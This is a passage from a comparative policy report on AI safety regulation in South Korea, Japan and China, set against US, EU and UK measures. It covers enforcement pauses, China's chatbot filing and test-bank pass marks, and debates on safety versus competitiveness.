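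The plan includes a good deal on user competence. The government wants every citizen to aim for a minimum level of AI literacy and organisations to improve literacy throughout their staff. But it also lists legal measures and technical controls built into models, so it hasn't reduced safety to user training. The user-competence hypothesis still fits Japan better than most of the other cases, because the statute includes a duty for citizens to learn about AI but no duty for developers to test their models.

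It is harder to tell what the institute has achieved. The second plan says the government has strengthened the institute, but gives no headcount and still calls for more recruitment. The Korean ministry told Money Today that Japan had published no evaluations of commercial models, though the ministry was defending its own record at the time.

Japan's clearest loss of protection came from a 2026 amendment to its privacy law, which lets organisations pass personal data to others without the person's consent if the data is used only for AI development or similar statistical work. This is narrowing in the strict sense, because consent used to be required. The amendment also introduced penalties for breaking the conditions of the exemption, whereas the AI Promotion Act has no penalties.

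### The ministry or the wording?

The Korean science ministry has a dual mandate to promote AI and regulate it. It pays for computing power and data for teams building national foundation models, and decides every six months which of them may continue. Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) reports that in August the ministry publicised that Epoch AI, an American research organisation, had included all four teams' models in its list of notable models. If one of those models caused serious harm, the ministry would have to investigate a project it had paid for and promoted.

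The ministry's choices account for much of the gap between the Act and its enforcement. The ministry set the compute threshold, added the other two tests, and suspended investigations as well as fines. It has said it sought to minimise obligations and sanctions. An independent regulator under the same statute could have investigated from the day the Act took effect.

But such a regulator might also have given companies some time, because the rules came so late. It also couldn't have used fines to much effect against a large company, because the National Assembly set them at $20,000. By Lee's count, only four kinds of conduct trigger a fine.

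The wording of Japan's Act almost entirely explains which safety measures are put into practice. The Cabinet Office administers the Act under a headquarters that the prime minister chairs and every minister belongs to. If a body responsible only for safety took over, companies would receive different advice but could still ignore it.

The wording of the laws therefore better explains the difference between the two countries, while the ministry's two roles help explain why Korea has done less than its law allows. The second explanation is less certain, because the ministry may simply have been doing what the president and the National Assembly wanted. Whether the ministry extends the pause in January 2027 will provide some evidence. Companies will have had the final rules for a year by then, so the ministry could not easily justify an extension by saying that the rules came late.

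### Answers for South Korea and Japan

| Question | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | AI businesses, with extra duties for high-impact systems and very large models. The science ministry enforces. | The government must study harms, issue guidelines and give advice. Businesses must cooperate. |
| Which harms count? | Harm to life, safety and basic rights, and deception by AI-generated content | Crime, data leaks, copyright infringement and other harm to people's rights. The plans add many more, including bias and cyberattacks. |
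| Does the duty bind? | Yes, with fines of up to 30 million won, but the ministry has suspended nearly all enforcement until at least January 2027. | Only weakly. Companies have a legal duty to cooperate, with no penalty. |
| What shows that someone carried it out? | 42 models tested after release, guidelines and a busy support desk, but no known investigation or fine | Guidelines, two plans and a promise to double the institute's staff, with little public evidence of results |

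## China's rule of equal weight for development and security

South Korea and Japan require little of AI developers before they release a product. China requires much more, even though a 2017 government plan set the goal of making the country a global leader in AI by 2030. Since August 2023, companies have had to test chatbots that could influence public opinion and file them with the government.

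The rule comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (the regulator of the internet, including online speech) issued with six other agencies. Article 3 commits the state to "placing equal emphasis on development and security", as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Chinese word *anquan* means both security and safety, according to a translator's note in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The rule can therefore cover a chatbot's mistakes as well as threats to the state.

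Article 3 gives development and security equal emphasis, but it doesn't settle whether testing is worth delaying a promising model by three months. It also provides for "tolerant and cautious" regulation, and a separate chapter encourages companies to share computing power and the state to open up public data. The effect of the development aim is easier to see by comparing the final duties with those in the stricter draft the regulator had published three months earlier.

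### What changed between April and July 2023

The draft's wording below comes from Huang, Toner and colleagues' (2023) translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*.

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Named research and development in its scope | Exempts research and use that don't serve the public |
| Outputs | Had to be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to increase accuracy |
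| Training data | Providers had to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take effective measures to increase these qualities |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Banned outputs | Retrain the model, or take similar steps, within three months | Act promptly and correct the model, with no fixed deadline, and report to the authorities |
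| User data | No profiling of users from what they type | No explicit ban on profiling, but no collection of unnecessary personal data |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) where no other law set a penalty | None of its own, though regulators can suspend a service and other laws still apply |

The change on research may be smaller than it looks, because the Chinese draft can be read as covering only research for public services. The change on accuracy was large, but regulators might have dropped the draft's standard even if they had not cared about growth. Language models sometimes invent facts, so no company could have met that standard.

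The rules on political content hardly changed. The final text drops the ban on content that may upset the economic or social order, but adds a ban on content that harms the nation's image. Providers are still responsible, as producers, for the content their models generate. The ban on discrimination remains and now includes discrimination based on health.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) attributes the softening to two pressures. ChatGPT had shown Chinese leaders that their companies were behind, just after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. The economy was also weak, with growth of 3.1% in 2022 and youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023. Scholars published suggestions for easing the draft, and the technology company Baidu quietly lobbied for similar changes. The state's economic planning agency signed the final Measures second, after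 the internet regulator, and signing order in China indicates influence. The government also put off a comprehensive AI law.

### How a chatbot gets its filing number

A provider first assesses its own service or hires someone to do it. At least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, normally sign an in-house report, which goes to the regulator with the filing. Specialised teams from the Cyberspace Administration have also audited models, focusing heavily on politically sensitive questions, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

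An app that merely calls a model someone else has filed only needs to register with the local internet office. It must display the name and number of the model it uses.

The Carnegie Endowment counts 64 generative AI filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports another 446 in 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives a total of 1,245 filings by 31 October 2026, plus 955 registered apps. The latest batch of 133 filings includes three services that run on phones and one built for human-like interaction.

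These figures are good evidence that the filing system operates, but they don't show how strict it is, because the notice doesn't include the number of rejected or abandoned applications. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) advertises the city's more than 200 filed models, about 30% of the national total, alongside its models' user numbers. Because filings also serve as a growth statistic, the safety procedure probably has local supporters, though they may care more about the number of filings than the quality of the tests.

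### The 31 risks and the pass marks

The Measures don't specify how to test a model. That came in February 2024 from Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the national standards committee for cybersecurity, in a document called TC260-003. Its 31 risks fall into five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods
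- nine kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including their privacy, reputation and physical or mental health
- two failures in services with higher safety needs, such as medical advice: badly inaccurate answers and useless ones

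Providers build three banks of test questions and should update them monthly. The main bank should have at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a third has at least 500 that it should answer.

Without the third bank, a cautious company could train its chatbot to refuse every question about China. The bank covers the country's political system, history and culture, among other subjects, so the model has to discuss these topics acceptably instead of avoiding them.

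Suppose a company tests a new chatbot by drawing questions at random from each bank.

| Test | Questions drawn | Result | Score | Required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 1,000 | 78 answers contain a listed risk | 92.2% safe | At least 90% | Pass |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | 287 refused | 95.7% refused | At least 95% | Pass |
| Questions to answer | 300 | 18 refused | 6% refused | At most 5% | Fail |

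The chatbot fails because it wrongly refuses too often. It would have passed with 15 such refusals. A failed item doesn't automatically end the application, since the company can explain what it has done and how it plans to meet the requirement.

The 90% mark is an average, which creates a weakness. If the main bank contains 2,000 questions, 50 of them on gender discrimination, a random draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of those. A model that gets every one of them wrong and everything else right scores

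1 − 25/1,000 = 97.5%

and passes comfortably. The arithmetic is the same for separatism, but it is hard to imagine the regulator's auditors overlooking that.

Providers must also check training data. They may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", and at least 96% of a manual sample of 4,000 items must be clean.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded TC260-003 and took effect in November 2025. It keeps the 31 risks, the sizes of the question banks and the pass marks. It also requires providers to check their models for backdoors and supply security updates for models on phones, according to CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is formally a recommended one, but it supports the compulsory filing process, so a company that ignored it would take a considerable risk. CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter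 parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

### Where dangerous capabilities appear

The tests examine what a chatbot says. A question about making a bomb could fall under the categories of terrorism or illegal content, but no test measures whether the model could break into a computer network or copy itself to another machine. This gap may help explain why CAISI found that a leading Chinese model would build software exploits step by step.

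Chinese officials and standards writers know about these dangers, but have dealt with them mostly in documents that put no testing duty on developers.

| Text | Force | Dangerous capabilities and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| TC260-003, February 2024 | Used for filing | Tells providers to watch for AI that may deceive people, copy itself or help create malware or biological and chemical weapons, but sets no test |
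| GB/T 45654, April 2025 | Recommended standard, used for filing | No counterpart to that passage |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Non-binding | Covers weapons of mass destruction, misuse of open models and loss of human control |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended October 2025 and in force since January 2026 | Law | General language on monitoring and assessing AI risks |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Adds a warning about AI that improves itself, and an annex on agents |

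The second row shows a small narrowing in the strict sense. The filing standard no longer mentions self-replication and biological weapons. Removing the passage took away little protection, because a company could comply with it by paying attention to these risks.

By contrast, the second version of TC260's governance framework introduced a principle of preventing loss of control, which Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called a "major leap", according to China Daily. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also saw significant changes in the risks covered, including effects on jobs, and noted a new system for grading risks. But the concern with political content remained.

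TC260 wrote its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework repeats the formula of equal weight, then calls promoting innovation the "first task" and preventing risks the starting point and the goal. An official could quote that sentence to support almost any decision.

The government has also begun to prepare for AI emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In discussions of AI Plus, an initiative to spread AI through the economy, some scholars similarly argued that adding AI must go with "subtracting" unsafe practices. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan still considered AI Plus more of a rallying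 cry than a plan assigning tasks to each ministry.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the existing safety rules mainly target content and security harms, not catastrophes. It calls for regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers commit in advance to safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. Seventeen Chinese companies had already pledged in December 2024 to assess safety before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking skills, but it didn't publish the results. Regulators already require exact pass rates for political answers, so they could presumably set pass rates for hacking tests too, although these would be harder to choose.

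### Did competition loosen the rules?

Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in Chinese AI policy, in which leaders favour growth when they think the country is behind and tighten control when they feel strong. The 2023 softening fits this pattern well, as do the rules on labelling AI-generated content that regulators adopted in March 2025, soon after DeepSeek's success restored official confidence.

But competition with the United States and the weak economy both favored softer rules in 2023, so we can't tell from the softening how much either mattered alone. The pass marks also fit the cycle poorly. TC260 set them in February 2024, when China was trying to catch up, and the national standard kept them in April 2025, when China's leaders felt much stronger. If strictness closely followed confidence, at least one of the pass marks would probably have changed.

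The other reading is that the Communist Party's concern for its own security kept the checks in place regardless of what the growth aim required. A Carnegie Endowment (2023) study found that information control was a central goal of China's first three sets of rules on algorithms and AI. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, calls information control a "core design requirement" of Chinese AI governance.

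The party was also willing to slow its AI companies down to keep control, even though China was well behind at the time. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, writes that some companies waited months for approval after the rules took effect, while others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

Sheehan's lesson for Washington is that regulation and competitiveness can coexist, since China largely caught up with the United States while it had the world's most burdensome AI rules. He doesn't claim that the rules caused the catch-up, which he attributes mainly to talent, capital and computing power. China's example is evidence against the view that safety checks must ruin an AI industry, but it doesn't show that the checks did little harm to the industry, because nobody knows what the companies that left the field would have built.

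The costs probably fell over time. Regulators learned from years of meetings with companies, and Carnegie Endowment researchers suggest that officials may also have come to see chatbots as less threatening than social media, because a bad answer reaches only one person, not the millions who can see a viral post. If so, part of the easing since 2023 came from officials seeing less danger rather than wanting more growth.

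Regime security better explains why China tests systems before release at all, while the duties it relaxed are better explained by competition and economic weakness. China loosened the rules on accuracy, research and deadlines but kept the checks on political content. The same system gives users of Chinese chatbots some protection, since discrimination and privacy are among the 31 risks. But the party's priorities give regulators less reason to insist on those protections. CSET likewise traces the standards to leaders' concern about objectionable political content.

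Neither reading supports the user-competence hypothesis. Providers must guide users towards a scientific understanding of AI and protect minors from over-reliance on it, but these duties don't replace the system tests.

### Answers for China

| Question | China |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | Providers of generative AI to the public, with assessment and filing for services that could influence public opinion. Research that doesn't serve the public is exempt. |
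| Which harms count? | Political content, discrimination, commercial violations, privacy and other personal rights. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear mainly in non-binding texts. |
| Does the duty bind? | Yes. Regulators can suspend a service, and other laws add penalties. The detailed standard is formally a recommendation. |
| What shows that someone carried it out? | 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by October 2026, along with reported audits and delays, but no published test scores or count of rejections |

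## What the cases share and where they differ

China plans to lead the world in AI and still makes companies test chatbots before release. Japan also wants a more competitive AI industry, but it only asks companies to cooperate. The table compares the cases on the same four questions. It lists South Korea and Japan separately and omits the bills in Congress, which have no record yet.

| Case | Who must act for safety? | Which harms count? | Does the duty bind? | What shows that someone carried it out? |
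|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Developers and deployers, if they choose | Physical harm, security, privacy, bias | Only NIST | The framework, with no reliable count of users |
| US agencies' own AI use | Federal agencies | Harm to rights and safety | Yes | Incomplete inventories |
| CAISI | CAISI | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse, foreign influence | Not on developers | Published tests, nearly all of Chinese models |
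| US testing order and Accord | Agencies and six companies | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, models that break into systems | Not on developers | Reported reviews of three companies' models |
| US AI literacy programmes | Workers, with help from employers | False outputs, leaked data, misuse at work | No | A free course, with no measure of errors caught |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Catastrophes | Yes | Uneven company frameworks, a lawsuit under older laws |
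| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | Harm to health, safety and rights, systemic risks | Yes, in stages | Questions to model developers, no known fine |
| UK institute | The institute | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of control | Not on developers | Published evaluations and research grants |
| South Korea | AI businesses | Harm to life, safety and rights, deception | Yes, but the ministry has suspended most enforcement | 42 models tested after release |
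| Japan | The government, with companies' cooperation | Crime, data leaks, other harm to rights | Weakly | Guidelines and two plans |
| China | Providers of public chatbots | Political content, discrimination, privacy, commercial violations | Yes | 1,245 filed services |

None of the records in the last column measures how much harm the work prevented.

### Where safety ended up

Only the Labor Department's literacy programmes put most of the safety work on users, and they didn't replace any developer duty. Among the laws, Japan's Act comes closest, because it asks citizens to learn about AI but doesn't require developers to test their models. The EU permanently weakened its training duty but only postponed its high-risk duties, which is the opposite of what the user-competence hypothesis predicts.

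National security testing is the main safety work at CAISI and a large part of it at the British institute. Both already leaned toward such testing in 2024, before either changed its name.

Delay is common. The EU postponed its requirements for hiring software by 16 months, and OMB gave American agencies the same extension. South Korea kept its start date but suspended enforcement. The Accord is the clearest example of a requirement becoming voluntary, since Biden had required some developers to report their safety tests. NIST's framework was voluntary from the start, so it isn't a retreat.

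Much of the safety work also survived. US agencies must still test and monitor high-impact AI, and China kept its pass marks. Most governments made several kinds of change at once. The EU, for example, delayed some duties, weakened another and added two bans in a single regulation.

### Three matched pairs

Trump signed both the 2019 and the 2025 leadership orders. In 2019 he asked for safe testing and public trust. In 2025 he set no safety aim and told advisers to look through Biden's programme for obstacles to American dominance. His overall aim was much the same both times, so that aim alone doesn't determine what happens to safety. But comparing the orders can't isolate the effect of their wording, because in 2019 Trump had no comparable programme to undo and ChatGPT didn't exist.

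The title of Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum begins with American leadership in AI and ends with AI's safety, security and trustworthiness. The AI Now Institute says the memorandum also recast the National AI Research Resource, a pilot meant to counter the concentration of power in the AI industry, as a competitiveness project. Biden pursued leadership while his safety institute was testing models, so Trump's pursuit of leadership didn't by itself require the changes of 2025.

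The American and British institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying safety claims, attributes the changes to independent causes but sees both as moves away from making pre-release checks for catastrophic risks the main public purpose.

The institutes' work has diverged more than their names have. The British institute still publicises results for leading American models and studies loss of control, while CAISI publishes mostly on Chinese models. Money is one likely reason. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) says that Britain's initial £100 million greatly exceeded the American institute's funding, and that Britain did not expect to match the United States or China in building models. An unflattering report on an American model may therefore be less awkward for the British government than for the American one.

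Both institutes depend on developers' goodwill. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that if a company refuses to share a model with the British institute before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a related risk that working closely with companies makes such institutes less willing to support tougher enforcement.

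South Korea and Japan offer the cleanest comparison of legal texts. Both laws list competitiveness as an aim, but only the Korean one has fines. Companies in either country currently run little risk of a penalty under these laws, so the comparison will be more informative once the Korean pause on fines ends.

### What best predicts the outcome?

The wording of a purpose statement predicts very little about the safety measures that follow. California's claim to lead the world accompanies binding duties, while Japan's competitiveness aim accompanies almost none. Operative wording is a better predictor, as when the Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models and CAISI did so.

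Naming a deliverable in statute seems to help the resulting document survive. NIST's framework, which a statute required, is still in use, whereas the AI Safety Institute had no statute and a press release was enough to change its mandate. But a statute doesn't guarantee timely work or enforcement. OMB was years late with guidance that Congress had required, and the Korean ministry suspended most enforcement of an Act that was already in force.

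An agency's other duties are a plausible explanation in South Korea, where the science ministry funds models it might have to investigate. California is a counterexample, because its emergency office doesn't promote AI but still read the incident-reporting duty narrowly after the Hugging Face attack.

An agency's budget seems to affect how much it does more than which harms it covers. The British institute has about eight times CAISI's money, but ministers told it not to work on bias.

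Shocks are the best predictor of new safety measures. Mythos prompted the American testing order, and the Accord followed reports of models breaking into other organisations' systems. The EU added its bans after people used Grok to make sexual images, and Japan replaced its plan after seven months because of AI agents. In each case the competitiveness aim already existed, so it can't explain the timing. But shocks don't determine whether a measure is binding, since Trump chose voluntary commitments and the EU chose prohibitions.

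Politics better explains what governments removed. Trump revoked Biden's order three days before signing his own, and the loss of equity checks fits his wider policy on diversity programmes. Public demand is a poor explanation for weaker safety rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries judged invented sets of AI rules. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. The preference for safety appeared in all seven countries, although in China it could have been due to chance (p = 0.072).

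People give up nothing by answering a survey, and they may vote on other issues. Industry pressure still looks like a better explanation than public opinion. The AI Now Institute notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called regulation "essential" before Congress and 15 months later was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision.

### What ten cases can't establish

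That makes six possible explanations. If each is either present or absent, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and ten cases can cover at most ten of them. Several explanations also tend to change together, as they did when Trump replaced Biden.

The cases aren't independent. Six are American, and four of those come from Trump's second administration. Governments also borrow from one another. South Korea uses the same compute threshold as California, and Japan used the British institute as its staffing benchmark.

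This report includes only cases that pair safety with competitiveness, so it has no comparison group of similar laws without a competitiveness aim. The cases show that a competitiveness clause can coexist with strict testing in one place and a voluntary pledge in another, but not how often safety would have narrowed without one. Some measures, such as the EU's new bans and the Accord, are too recent to judge.

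### Evidence from larger collections of texts

A comparison group would be hard to find. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 states for national AI strategies, found 95, and coded 74 by goals, approaches and principles. AI leadership is a goal in 59 of the coded strategies and ethical use of AI appears in 68, so at least 53 contain both (59 + 68 − 74).

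The pairing is so common that it can't explain much of the difference between countries. Only 23 strategies include human rights as a goal, and 15 include national security. The low figure for national security suggests that the American and British emphasis on it may be unusual, though a strategy is a rough guide to what an agency tests.

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) used software to score AI policies on five themes, including safety, national security and industrial policy. They interviewed 24 experts, defined 31 items across the themes, and calibrated the software on 91 mostly American policies. They then checked it on another 883 documents, all from US federal, state and local government.

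The tool cuts each policy into overlapping passages of 200 words. A language model turns each passage, and each item's definition, into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a and b are two such lists, their similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which the tool reports on a scale up to 100. For each item, it keeps only the best-matching passage, and the theme's score is the weighted average of those matches. California's SB 53 gets its safety score as follows.

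| Safety item | Weight | Best match in SB 53 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | 25% | 55.7 | 13.9 |
| Incident reporting | 15% | 62.7 | 9.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 15% | 53.9 | 8.1 |
| Human oversight | 15% | 52.6 | 7.9 |
| Whistleblower protection | 10% | 58.3 | 5.8 |
| Outside audits | 10% | 47.7 | 4.8 |
| Physical and individual safety | 10% | 53.8 | 5.4 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **55.3** |

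Carvão and colleagues warn that the scores measure whether a topic is present, not whether the text promotes, restricts or exempts it. SB 53, for example, mentions outside evaluators and scores 47.7 for audits, but it doesn't require outside audits. Trump's order on AI education never uses the word "safety" and scores 40.6 on the safety theme. His December 2025 order against state AI laws scores 49.3, only six points below SB 53. Carvão and colleagues add that this kind of model tends to compress scores into a narrow range.

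The researchers classified seven items from Trump's AI Action Plan as safety items, but all seven scored 5 to 11 points higher on national security than on safety. SB 53 and NIST's framework both scored higher on safety. These results bear directly on the national security hypothesis and fit the view that the administration treats safety largely as a security matter.

However, the two themes overlap because both include cybersecurity. When the researchers compared their tool with two commercial language models on the larger collection, the main disagreement was over whether documents belonged under safety or national security. I would therefore give the result little weight without the agency records, which agree with it.

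Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, coded 13 African national strategies, the African Union's strategy, and 35 speeches, press releases and other public statements. They read the texts themselves because they had too few for reliable statistics. All 14 strategies put a high emphasis on development. Six put a low emphasis on safety, two (Nigeria's and Morocco's) put a high emphasis on it, and the other six fell in between.

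The African strategies that discuss risks mostly cover disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses, with little on concentrated power or very capable models. British ministers made nearly the opposite choice when they excluded bias and kept loss of control.

One explanation is that poorer countries treat AI safety as a luxury. Iluobe and Selvan think this is incomplete, because some of the harm has already happened. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions.

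A government's official statements can also conflict. Ethiopia's strategy rates medium to high on safety, but its leaders' speeches rate low. Translation adds another difficulty. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains that Chinese uses one root for safety and security, so a Chinese text may not show a shift from one to the other.

Above all, none of these methods would detect South Korea's suspension of enforcement from the Act itself, because the ministry suspended it without changing the statute. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, try to get closer to practice by matching aims to policy tools. They find that growth aims often come with funding, while ethical aims often lack matching rules. This finding seems plausible, but they report their sample size only as "15-20" strategies.

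### Do competitiveness and safety conflict?

Abiri (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025) argues that governments are giving up safety rules in the hope of winning a race and restoring the rules later. He says this makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules seriously slow innovation, and moving faster makes the country safer overall. He disputes all three. On the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

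Trump's decision to postpone the May 2026 testing order fits Abiri's account well, since he gave America's lead as his reason. But fast diffusion also complicates the case for regulation. If dangerous abilities spread within months, one country's rules can't keep them from everyone else for long. Strict rules would still prevent harm at home, but dealing with the wider danger would require international agreements. Governments have also deregulated less than Abiri's title suggests. China kept its tests, and Trump later signed a testing order.

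Khlaaf and Myers West object instead that talk of an arms race lets AI companies decide how much risk is acceptable. They contrast this with nuclear power. Even during the Cold War, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the ordinary risks of daily life. He thought experts should measure risks and leave society to decide which ones to accept.

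The complaint is about military AI, but it applies to several civilian cases too. NIST sets no acceptable level of risk, and the companies that signed the Accord will write their own standards. China's rule that at least 90% of a chatbot's answers must be safe comes closer to a public threshold, although it measures content rather than deaths.

There is a good case for security testing, because helping someone make a biological weapon is a safety problem by any definition, and governments have classified information that companies and universities lack. Nobody can yet estimate the yearly death rate from a model escaping its developer's control, so a numerical limit like Starr's would be hard to apply. That difficulty doesn't justify leaving the decision to the companies, since a public body could still ban specific behaviour or require a shutdown plan.

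The more hopeful view is that safety helps a country compete. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. Most of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation. One review he cites found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and somewhat encouraged cleaner technology. CAISI's work on making AI agents harder to hijack fits this view, as would a clearer Korean definition of high-impact AI.

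Customer trust works best as an incentive for safety when the customer is also the person at risk. An employer may be happy with hiring software that unfairly rejects older applicants, because the applicants aren't the customers. Trust can also rise without any improvement in the product, such as after a reassuring advertising campaign. Even if the average effect on competitiveness is small, the costs for new companies may be large.

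In *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, Marar (2026) argues that heavy rules can damage both innovation and safety. Marar, who works at the market-oriented Mercatus Center, cites a study that found 33% fewer new apps than expected in Europe's mobile market after the EU's privacy law, and an estimate of $55 billion in compliance costs from California's. On safety, he argues that privacy rules can deprive developers of representative data, which can worsen bias in models and make fraud detection less accurate.

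The trade-off is real, but the figures are an unreliable guide to the cost of AI safety rules. The California estimate covers between 15,643 and 570,066 businesses, so the average cost could be anywhere from about $96,000 to $3.5 million per business. Fewer apps may also mean fewer apps that misuse personal data. And many AI duties don't restrict data. The EU's high-risk rules, for example, require developers to check their training data for bias, which should reduce it.

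Marar is more persuasive about overlapping state laws, which can cost a small company a lot without making anyone safer. A single national rule, strict or lax, would address that.
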